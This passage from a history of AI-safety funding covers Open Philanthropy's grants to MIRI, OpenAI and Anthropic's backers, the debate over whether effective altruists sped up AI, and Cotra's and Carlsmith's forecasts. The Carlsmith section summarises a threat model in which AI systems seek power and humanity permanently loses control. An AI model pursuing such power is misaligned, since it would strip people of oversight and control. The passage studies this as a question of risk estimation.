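His main worry was that the mathematics would not apply to the machines people built. He knew of no case in which a complete theory of this sort had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system. One such theory is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns about its surroundings and pursues rewards. Two very accomplished researchers told him AIXI had inspired them, but it didn't seem to have been applicable to real systems. Researchers also found it extremely hard to relate the best AI systems of the day to such theories, so the sooner advanced AI arrived, the less likely the research was to apply to it.

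Dewey also thought that more AI researchers would have taken up the work if it were very promising. Hostility to MIRI could not easily explain their lack of interest, because Stuart Russell and others had adopted other problems MIRI had proposed, such as how to specify human values. Because of these two doubts, Dewey estimated about a 20 per cent chance that mature work of this kind would significantly help people to build safe AI if they did little other safety research.

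They would also do other research, and Dewey preferred an approach, taken largely from Christiano, of training an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. The AI would not need a perfect grasp of human values, because even a rough one would rule out killing the user, and it could learn to check with people when unsure. Allowing for such alternatives, Dewey cut his estimate to about 10 per cent.

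He saw that his argument was weakened by the possibility that good work by MIRI could go unnoticed because of how MIRI wrote and whom it knew. He was fairly sure that its work on decision theory, the study of how to choose between actions, was a real advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up either. He did not think this explained the reaction to MIRI's AI research, since the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and had praised some of them.

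Soares replied that basic theory often helps indirectly. Bayes's rule for updating probabilities, for example, helped machine learning researchers see why some methods work, though it was not developed to repair an AI system. He also did not think every small bug would end in disaster. He thought the most likely failures were that a careful team would be unable to build advanced AI at all, or would see that its system was unsafe but not know how to fix it. A commenter quotes another defence in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI’s Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, which compares safety research to an investment portfolio. On this view, MIRI's work was worth funding because it relied on a combination of assumptions that nobody else was exploring and that might prove right.

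Dewey largely accepted the portfolio argument. He was willing to fund some of this research at a 10 per cent chance of success because few others would, but he thought MIRI was already about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. His main worry has since gained support, because the most capable AI systems have come from deep learning, where the advisers expected MIRI's mathematics to help least. That does not show that training on human judgements will be enough to keep such systems safe.

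### One favourable reviewer

A few months after Dewey's assessment, Open Philanthropy raised its annual funding for MIRI to two and a half times the previous amount. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, it explained the increase largely by citing a machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. It said the reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by at least one of its close advisers and by the field generally. Until then, it had found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's research.

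On balance, the views of Open Philanthropy's advisers still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made several other grants for AI safety since 2016, so it worried less that people would read a large grant to MIRI as a special endorsement.

The new grant was for $1.25 million a year, half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020. It depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the policy behind this limit, which was that Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding because the organisation would then be too fragile if the support ended.

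One enthusiastic review of the logical induction paper was a sensible reason to think better of MIRI, but a weak basis for a $3.75 million grant. Open Philanthropy had already consulted four advisers and eight outsiders, and a funder that keeps asking experts about a project will eventually find one who likes it. But the earlier outside reviews were all of other papers, and MIRI itself thought logical induction more impressive than its older work.

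A philosopher of science made a harsher complaint on the movement's forum, in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*. Open Philanthropy had explained a $500,000 grant at length and then justified one more than seven times as large in a few lines. When the author asked for the criteria, Open Philanthropy replied by email that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning, and that "we don't have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning". However, Open Philanthropy promised on its website to explain its reasoning and reservations about many of its grants.

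The author also criticized the method, arguing that a panel of experts should have judged the project, that MIRI's publication record should have counted for more, and that an open call for proposals would have found the best team for the problem. The post compared the sum with the European Research Council's starting grants of about €1.5 million, which is a poor comparison because those grants support a single researcher's project and this one paid for about half of an institute. The objection to secrecy is much stronger. Anonymous review is normal in science, but in 2016 Open Philanthropy had published most of the reviews without the names. In 2017 other donors could read neither the reviewer's name nor the argument, so they could not check the evidence that had changed the funder's mind.

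### The "hits-based" defence

Open Philanthropy defended such a grant with its policy of "hits-based giving", under which a funder accepts that most of its risky grants will achieve little because it expects a few great successes to make up for them. If a funder makes ten grants of equal size, each with a one in ten chance of doing a hundred times as much good as it costs, most will probably fail, but on average the ten together will do ten times as much good as they cost. Such a funder looks for projects that might be huge successes, so one excellent judge who sees that potential can outweigh several who are unimpressed. A panel that wants agreement would tend to reject the strange projects the policy is meant to find.

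This is a good answer to the demand for a panel but a weaker one on secrecy. When Karnofsky set out the policy in 2016, he warned that Open Philanthropy would not always be able to justify its decisions fully in writing, and he was right that some good judgements are hard to put on paper. But in this case somebody had written the reasons down. Open Philanthropy could not publish them because it lacked the reviewer's permission, which has nothing to do with tolerance for risk.

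### The retraining grant

Claire Zabel, who investigated the small 2018 grant for Open Philanthropy, recommended $150,000 so that MIRI could pay stipends to programmers and other technical people considering a move into AI safety. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI thought the stipends would make it easier for them to leave their jobs and work on safety full-time. The grant did not depend on anyone's opinion of logical induction.

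### The Committee for Effective Altruism Support

From 2019 a committee, rather than one programme officer, decided the size of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI. Open Philanthropy set up the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, made up of its own staff and outside advisers who knew the grantees, to decide how much to give some of its largest grantees in the movement. Members read material from each organisation, discussed it, and then voted by dividing a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set the size of each grant.

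Averaging helps an organisation that splits opinion. If three members would give it nothing, $1 million and $5 million, it gets $2 million, twice what the middle member wanted. The member who favoured $5 million would have had much less effect under majority rule. Open Philanthropy chose averages to leave room for individual judgement. MIRI was the sort of grantee that could gain from this, but Open Philanthropy did not publish the votes on it.

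*Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains why Open Philanthropy wanted a committee. Staff had struggled to judge how large grants to these organisations should be. They also felt they were providing too little oversight and vetting, given how much of the organisations' money came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy added that individual donors sometimes seemed to think it had investigated more deeply than it had. Readers of the long 2016 assessment could easily have made that mistake about MIRI's later grants.

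Open Philanthropy's explanations then became very short. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* stated that the pros and cons were much as in earlier accounts and that the committee had set the amount. Open Philanthropy used nearly the same words for the 2020 grant, which was almost three times as large. Neither page explains why Open Philanthropy was giving MIRI so much more.

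The committee's name is fairly good evidence of how Open Philanthropy classed MIRI. The committee also sized grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and MIRI (2019) quoted the committee's description, which refers to grantees "in the effective altruism community", without objecting. But Open Philanthropy filed MIRI's grants under risks from advanced AI, and the Centre's under growing a community of people who study humanity's long-run future. The committee also handled Ought, an AI research group, according to Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)*. Open Philanthropy saw MIRI as an AI research organisation whose people belonged to the movement, and the committee's involvement doesn't mean that it paid MIRI to build the movement.

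### The 2020 grant

The last grant was the largest MIRI had received. Together with about $1.06 million still due from the 2019 grant, it provided $4.38 million a year for two years, which MIRI (2020) estimated at roughly 60 per cent of its predicted budgets. This was a larger share than Open Philanthropy had wanted to provide in 2017. At the same time, MIRI announced grants of $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival, and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund.

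Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750 as its share of the money. The other $1.46 million was due to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, under a new partnership with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, but other funders paid Delo's part, so MIRI got the full sum.

The grant paid for general support during years that included MIRI's large research push of 2020 and 2021. A MIRI employee, commenting under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the push the right bet but said it had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". The same employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. Dewey had used a different measure of success, asking whether the work would help anyone build a safe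 AI.

### How much of MIRI's income was it?

The tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* give MIRI's total income, and MIRI's announcements give most of Open Philanthropy's payments. Open Philanthropy's share of that income is easiest to calculate for 2018. MIRI received $1.25 million from the 2017 grant and $150,000 for retraining that year, which together made up about 25 per cent of its $5,708,399 income.

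In 2019 MIRI was due $1.25 million from the 2017 grant and $1,056,250 from the new one, a total of $2,306,250. MIRI's income that year was $4,756,765, so Open Philanthropy's share was about 48 per cent, or about 60 per cent if the extra $540,000 awarded that November also arrived before the end of the year. These figures assume that MIRI counted each payment in the year it arrived. It probably did, because its contributions from all donors in 2020 were less than the 2020 grant alone, so it cannot have counted that whole grant in 2020.

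The share roughly doubled in a year, only partly because Open Philanthropy gave more. Excluding the November addition, its payments rose by about $0.9 million, while MIRI's income from other sources fell by nearly $1.9 million. Cryptocurrency helps explain such swings. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave in 2018 and 2021, first among its largest contributors and Open Philanthropy second.

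### The end of the grants

MIRI received no new Open Philanthropy grant in the two years after the 2020 award. The forum's entry on the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* put Open Philanthropy's total support at over $14.7 million as of July 2022, which matches the sum of the five grants. The last grant covered 2020 and 2021. In February 2022, Open Philanthropy replaced the committee that had decided the grant's size with two of its own teams.

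*MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* explained the gap by saying that MIRI had not had to raise money for some time, because it had received large donations in 2020 and 2021 and its plans for alignment research had become less ambitious. This is plausible, since MIRI's income in 2021 was $25.6 million, nearly four times what it spent, but it explains only why MIRI did not need to ask for money. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have said publicly why it made no further grant, and some people later claimed that MIRI's forecasts about AI had counted against it. MIRI next received money from the same fortune in early 2026, through a $10 million donation that its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) credited to Dustin Moskovitz himself.

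## OpenAI and Anthropic: grants, board seats and personal ties, 2015 to 2022

In March 2017, seven months before it recommended $3.75 million for MIRI, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would also join OpenAI's board. OpenAI said it wanted to build safe AI, but most of its work at the time was on making AI more capable, so Open Philanthropy was helping to fund the technology whose risks it was trying to reduce.

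### The reasons for the grant

According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. The grant bought no shares. Karnofsky and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems and good basic research.

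Open Philanthropy's main reason for the grant was this partnership. It wanted to be close to one of the few groups outside universities and government that employed leading researchers and were openly trying to build transformative AI. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. Such a group could offer safety researchers good jobs and make their field more respectable.

Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Its advisers had also thought MIRI's mathematics especially unlikely to help if AI arrived that soon. Open Philanthropy found it very hard to plan for events more than ten years away, so a working relationship with a leading laboratory seemed more useful than funding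 one line of research.

Open Philanthropy also considered how much of OpenAI's funding it would provide. A grantee that gets most of its income from one funder answers mainly to that funder, who must then either give advice that nobody else balances or leave the grantee with almost no accountability. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its share because OpenAI had plenty of other backers. But this also meant that OpenAI could do without Open Philanthropy's money and ignore its advice, so Karnofsky would have to rely on persuasion.

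When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents and misuse. By 2017 OpenAI was saying it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them. It called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us", though it expected that they might disagree in future.

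Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, doubted that OpenAI wanted the money at all. The grant was, by Hoffman's count, larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman reasoned that if even that sum meant little to OpenAI, it must have given up the seat in return for Open Philanthropy's public support for it as a safety project.

An insider's comment in the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* partly supports Hoffman. The commenter, who had reread messages from 2016 and put questions to Karnofsky, wrote that a board seat was normal for a large early backer. According to the comment, Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, was relaxed about the arrangement and would have been glad to have Open Philanthropy but would not have minded a refusal. That fits Hoffman's premise that OpenAI could manage without the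 money. The comment doesn't establish whether OpenAI wanted the endorsement, which is a guess about motives.

### Advisers, housemates and a fiancée

Near the end of its explanation, Open Philanthropy disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

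These ties matter because Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading groups "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", at least two of whom worked for OpenAI. Few experts in 2017 would have left OpenAI off such a list, and Open Philanthropy also talked to other AI laboratories and safety groups before choosing a partner. But whether to pay $30 million for a seat on OpenAI's board was a harder question, and the views of OpenAI's employees deserved much less weight on it. Open Philanthropy disclosed the conflict of interest but did not explain what, if anything, it had done to limit the conflict's effect.

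Daniela Amodei later served as OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, so for part of his time on the board, Karnofsky oversaw work that his partner was responsible for. Moskovitz has thanked her for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco, long before she held that post, for his first meeting with Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

### What the board seat achieved

The insider who had questioned Karnofsky described his role as making room for safety and governance concerns and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them, but admitted in the same comment that it is hard to show what difference any one board member makes. Karnofsky himself told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, and that OpenAI had done some good things and set some important precedents. He acknowledged that faster progress in AI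 leaves less time to prepare, which he called bad but not the only consideration.

Both accounts are modest, and neither gives an example of a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without him. Open Philanthropy had planned to review the partnership informally every year, and more deeply after three years, to see whether it had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". As of 2025, it had not added the results of any review to the grant's page.

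Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped to start a rival company, Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, took a seat with his support. In November 2023 the board, including Toner, dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and she left the board. Some critics think the seat never carried much power. Others think it was the most valuable thing the grant had bought, and that people who cared about safety should have fought harder to keep such seats.

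### How Anthropic began and who paid for it

Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Dario Amodei, until then OpenAI's vice-president of research, became chief executive and Daniela Amodei became president, and both still held these posts when the company filed to list its shares in October 2026, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, AI Business reported in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). One was Christopher Olah, who had advised Open Philanthropy in its 2016 review of MIRI.

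Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round that May. Jaan Tallinn, MIRI's long-standing donor, led the round, and Moskovitz took part. A second round followed in 2022, when the company had about 40 staff. Its leader was Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. People often lump these investments together with the OpenAI grant as "EA money", but the payers and the terms were different:

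| Money | Who supplied it | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million for OpenAI, 2017 | Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | A board seat and no shares |
| $124 million for Anthropic, 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and others | Shares |
| $580 million for Anthropic, 2022 | Bankman-Fried, his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research | Shares; about $500 million of them went to FTX and carried no votes |

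Open Philanthropy is not among the named investors in either round. Moskovitz invested personally and, unlike a grant, his investment could make him richer. Anthropic did not name him as an investor in the second round. Tallinn has stressed that FTX bought its shares only once the company was well under way. FTX did invest after the founding, but its $500 million was four times the size of the entire first round.

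Tallinn has also addressed why he invests in AI despite fearing it. He thinks his critics are wrong to assume that AI would arrive much more slowly without his money. But he calls their criticism fair under functional decision theory, an approach developed at MIRI in which people choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. If all worried investors stayed out, that might change a good deal, even though one investor staying out may change very little. Wei Dai, the LessWrong contributor whom Karnofsky had quoted against the Singularity Institute in 2012, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

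### From the funder to the company

The personal ties between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic later grew closer. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. He said that he no longer did much grantmaking, and that outsiders' uncertainty about his role was a problem, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. He then joined Anthropic, and discussed the case for working there in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

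Joe Carlsmith, who had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since the start of 2019, also left for Anthropic, to help design the character of its Claude models. He published a long explanation of his views on safety-minded people working at leading AI companies. He showed the text to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, but wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

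Anthropic and its early backers had personal ties about as close as separate organisations can have, regardless of the later dispute over whether the company counts as EA. Those ties don't show how much either side influenced the other. Karnofsky and Carlsmith joined Anthropic years after it first raised money, so their moves can't explain how the company started.

### The charge that effective altruists sped up AI

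In 2026, Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI for 13 years, called effective altruists a major early source of money and talent for "two of the leading AI companies burning the commons". Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had mentioned a related view in 2021, the physicist Michael Nielsen's, that concern about AI risk had helped lead to the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not endorse this view, but he thought effective altruists had not grappled with it much.

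Part of the charge about talent concerns careers advice. In 2021 the 80,000 Hours job board listed several OpenAI jobs unrelated to safety. In 2025 the essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* complained that 80,000 Hours was still sending talented engineers to Anthropic. It argues that Anthropic's early researchers had repeatedly chosen work that sped up AI, and that the community should judge the company by its original promise to put safety first.

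Anthropic's first funding announcement gives this some support. In it, the company listed its team's earlier work with some pride, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the "scaling laws" that describe how models improve as developers make them bigger, and GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that showed many people how far the technology could go. Even research with a safety purpose could have this effect. Several alignment researchers worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI system that some people see as a forerunner of ChatGPT.

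The blogger Scott Alexander gave the main reply in 2026. He argued that without safety-minded people in the companies, Anthropic would not exist, and OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI would be racing with safety teams that did little more than stop chatbots from using bad words. In his view, the world would have gained a couple of years, but the extra time would not have helped. He thought the important thing was how worried people are by the time AI becomes dangerous, and that they would have become worried later too.

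Oliver Habryka of Lightcone answered that more than 200 people who feared AI had gone to work at Anthropic or tried to gain influence inside OpenAI. He argued that they could instead have drafted treaties, prepared material for members of Congress and worked towards talks between the United States and China. If he is right, the extra years would have been valuable, because more people would have been available to use them well.

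### What would have happened otherwise

To prove the charge, critics would have to show that OpenAI and Anthropic would have started later or grown more slowly without this money and these people, and that no rival would have taken their place. Defenders would have to show that safety-minded staff changed the companies' behavior more than they could have from outside, and enough to make up for any time lost.

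The insider who had spoken to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have got started without the grant at "effectively 0%". OpenAI was already more than a year old. The insider thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and its for-profit arm, or that its first donors would have given more.

Another commenter replied that the grant could have mattered even if OpenAI would have survived without it. In a simple model, each $1 million spent on research has an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a spectacular result. If OpenAI could otherwise spend $100 million, the $30 million grant raised its chance of at least one such result from about 63 per cent to 73 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ and 1 − 0.99¹³⁰). If it could otherwise spend $1 billion, success was practically certain with or without the grant.

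The answer depends partly on how much money OpenAI could actually draw on. Its first backers had pledged up to $1 billion, which would make $30 million a small sum, but Bensinger recalls that OpenAI was short of cash in those years despite Musk's promises. Someone who had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, also objected to the urn analogy itself. They said investors there had needed only an exciting story and some smaller milestones, so a laboratory could raise more money without a spectacular result.

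For Anthropic, the case is stronger on people than on money, because the founders were much harder to replace. A company led by OpenAI's former head of research could probably have raised $124 million from ordinary investors, though perhaps on worse terms. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful or faster. Critics who say that Anthropic sped up the AI race seldom consider that the founders might have sped up OpenAI instead.

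The defenders' argument works best for Anthropic, where people worried about AI were in charge from the start. At OpenAI, several of the safety researchers whose presence was supposed to reassure outsiders had left by the middle of 2021. Whether they made OpenAI safer depends partly on how much of their influence lasted after that, which neither Karnofsky nor Alexander explains in his account.

### Did MIRI start the race?

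Alexander also directed the charge back at MIRI, which he held "directly responsible for all of our current problems" because it had introduced DeepMind to its funders, got Altman and Musk interested in AI, and made Silicon Valley excited about superintelligence. Habryka called the claim about DeepMind totally absurd. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who disagreed with much of what Bensinger had written, thought this point quite unfair to MIRI.

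The introduction did happen, and a comment under *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* traces it to the Singularity Summit of 2010, where DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Peter Thiel, their first major investor. The comment cites a tweet by Altman and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, tell the story themselves.

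The charge should be narrower, though. Legg did not get his ambition from the institute. He had popularised the term "AGI" and written theoretical papers about it, and the institute had once awarded him a prize. People often name Tallinn as a founding backer of DeepMind, but he says he took no part in the first funding round. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

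The evidence is thinner for OpenAI. In his tweet, Altman credited Yudkowsky with an important role in OpenAI's creation, and in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But Altman did not attend the Puerto Rico conference that January, though Musk did. Later that year Altman held a dinner in Menlo Park to discuss a new AI organisation. The known guests included Musk, Dario Amodei, Christiano and Olah, but nobody from MIRI. By a common account, Musk's main motive for backing OpenAI was fear of what Hassabis might do with AGI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had probably reached more people in Silicon Valley by then than anything MIRI had published.

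Yudkowsky has never claimed OpenAI as an achievement, and in 2021 he wrote that its launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that nothing else its founders did in their lives would matter by comparison. Bensinger calls the story that MIRI helped start the deep learning boom a myth, citing a thread in which Yudkowsky disputes it. He says the story spreads because it is funny and because Altman is good at spreading stories that help him. Bensinger doubts that MIRI sped up AI on balance, and thinks any such effect was small. He says fear of shortening timelines has constrained nearly everything he has written at MIRI. He also says that when MIRI staff privately expressed doubts about OpenAI in OpenAI's early days, people told them they had to support Altman and Musk because Hassabis could not be trusted.

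Bensinger's denial is convincing about OpenAI but less so about DeepMind. Thiel invested when few investors took AGI seriously, and nobody can say how long Hassabis and Legg would have needed to find another backer. One commenter under *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* objected that this kind of blame goes too far back, since nobody should blame Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity for Hiroshima. An introduction to an investor is a more direct contribution than a scientific paper, but DeepMind's founders and Thiel still made their own decisions.

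Bensinger says he is usually sceptical when people blame somebody for worsening the race, because others might have done the same thing in their place. He makes a partial exception for effective altruists, whose combination of traits he considers unusual. To be consistent, MIRI's defenders have to apply the same reasoning to the Singularity Institute, which was far more unusual in 2010 than Open Philanthropy was in 2017. If rarity makes a contribution harder to excuse, the introduction to Thiel is harder to excuse than the grant to OpenAI, although the grant came with a much larger role in the company.

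## Forecasts of AI and their power over funding, 2020 to 2022

Open Philanthropy recommended its last grant to MIRI in February 2020. Over the next fourteen months, two of its staff published long reports on AI. Ajeya Cotra gave a median date of about 2050 for AI that transforms the world. Joe Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that AI would seize power and ruin humanity's future by 2070. Yudkowsky expected disaster much sooner and thought it far more likely, and he came to believe that views like Cotra's and Carlsmith's had determined who got funding. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) invited people who had been there to prove him wrong, and many of them tried to do so.

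### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a passage that Matthew Barnett quoted in a reply to Yudkowsky, she explained that world output grew by about 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 and about 1 per cent a year after 1850. A similar tenfold jump today would mean growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year, enough to double the world economy in under four years. Barnett still thought in 2025 that a median around 2050 was reasonable for such an extreme event.

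Her method has four steps.

1. **Compare training with something in nature.** Nobody knows how much computing it will take to train such an AI, so Cotra used the brain as a guide. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ basic operations a second, and thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, then growing up takes about 10²⁴ operations. Other comparisons give much larger numbers.
2. **Allow for better methods.** Programmers learn to get the same result with less computing. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that matching a landmark image-recognition program took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012.
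3. **Estimate what people can afford.** Chips get cheaper and companies spend more, so the largest training run grows every year. Cotra expected somebody to spend $1 billion on one by 2025.
4. **Find the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount.** Because each input is uncertain, the answer is a spread of probabilities over many years.

Cotra did not know which comparison was right, so she used six and weighted them by how plausible she found them. A commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* set out her assumptions:

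| Comparison | What it supposes | Operations needed with 2020 methods (median) | Requirement halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as a person's upbringing, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Neural network, short tasks | A brain-sized network learns from quick feedback | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| Genome | The network has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
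| Neural network, medium tasks | Feedback takes longer | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
| Neural network, long tasks | Feedback takes longer still | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computing as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

The largest of these numbers is ten trillion times the smallest, which sounds hopeless for a forecast, but exponential growth shrinks the difference. Suppose that training needs 10³² operations in 2020, that this requirement halves every two years, and that the largest affordable run is 10²⁴ operations and doubles every year. The gap is a factor of 10⁸, or nearly 27 doublings. It closes by one and a half doublings a year, so the two meet after about 18 years, in 2038. If training needed a million times more computing, they would meet in about 2051. (Cotra's own model is less simple, because she assumed that improvements in method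 would eventually run out.)

In *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave the result as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra rounded the median to 2050 and wrote that the results had been close to her overall view at the time. She also moved her own median to an earlier date, about 2040.

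### Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors

In 2021 Yudkowsky replied with a long essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He mainly argued that a brain and an AI use computing so differently that the amount one needs is no useful guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. On this view, averaging the six comparisons or putting wide margins around them doesn't help, because all six are irrelevant. He later summed up his answer to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", and added that if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her dates were too late.

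The best defence of Cotra came from a researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, an Open Philanthropy grantee. He thought her method was a bad way to predict AI but better than all the others. He argued that engineers and evolution also do things differently in other fields, yet when people compared natural and man-made objects, the gap in performance was often similar across fields. He admitted that the support for this was an eight-page document and that the idea was hard to reconcile with how machines work. He also thought the dates in her 2020 forecast were too late, mainly because she left out how early AI systems would speed up research on later ones.

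Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led work on the scenario *AI 2027*, found the model useful for a different reason. He replaced the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as proof that people start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo said that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. Both can be true. The model gives 2030 or 2050 depending on the user's judgement, which makes it a way of organising a disagreement, and Yudkowsky's complaint is fair only against someone who treats 2050 as a finding.

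### Carlsmith's 5 per cent

Carlsmith's report, "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", breaks the danger into six claims about the years up to 2070. He estimated the probability of each claim, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, acts and understands its situation well enough to gain power | 65% | 65% |
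| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems safely than to build unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This goes on until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

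Yudkowsky calls this way of arguing the "multiple stage fallacy". His standard example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each about a 50 per cent chance, and concluded that Trump had roughly a 2 per cent chance. People who list stages tend to give each a moderate probability, because anything close to 100 per cent feels rash. They also tend to forget that each probability should assume that the earlier stages have happened. For example, if AI systems have escaped human control and done a trillion dollars of damage, humanity's defences must be weaker than most people now think, and that should raise the estimate for the next stage. Listing the stages of one route to disaster also leaves out other routes.

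A defender can reply that the multiplication is correct if the six numbers are, so a critic has to say which of them is too low. Listing the numbers separately makes this easy and lets anyone who suspects a bias see how much it would change the result. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five numbers raises the result from 5 to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 2 per cent. The result is so sensitive to these numbers that nobody should have relied on the 5 per cent to choose grants, but this does not make the calculation fallacious.

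The first two claims are about whether anyone builds the technology. Someone who takes them for granted, as Yudkowsky does, should multiply only the last four, which gives about 10 per cent. In May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, Carlsmith added a note in which he raised his overall estimate to above 10 per cent.

### The charge and the test

In December 2025, Yudkowsky charged that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists, especially those at Oxford, had arrived at bad forecasts by bad reasoning. He said that these forecasts controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them over better ones. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports were representative, and that MIRI should address those views if it wanted money. He did not name the staff or date the conversation, and nobody who replied confirmed or denied it.

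He also said he would change his mind if people who expected AI within 30 years, or who put the chance of utter ruin above 10 per cent, had been in a position to decide where large sums of money went, or if Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Staff discussions or forum posts about them would not be enough. Nor would he give credit for a statement such as "10 per cent by 2036", which he compared to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship telling passengers heading for the lifeboats that there is a 10 per cent chance of sinking within the week.

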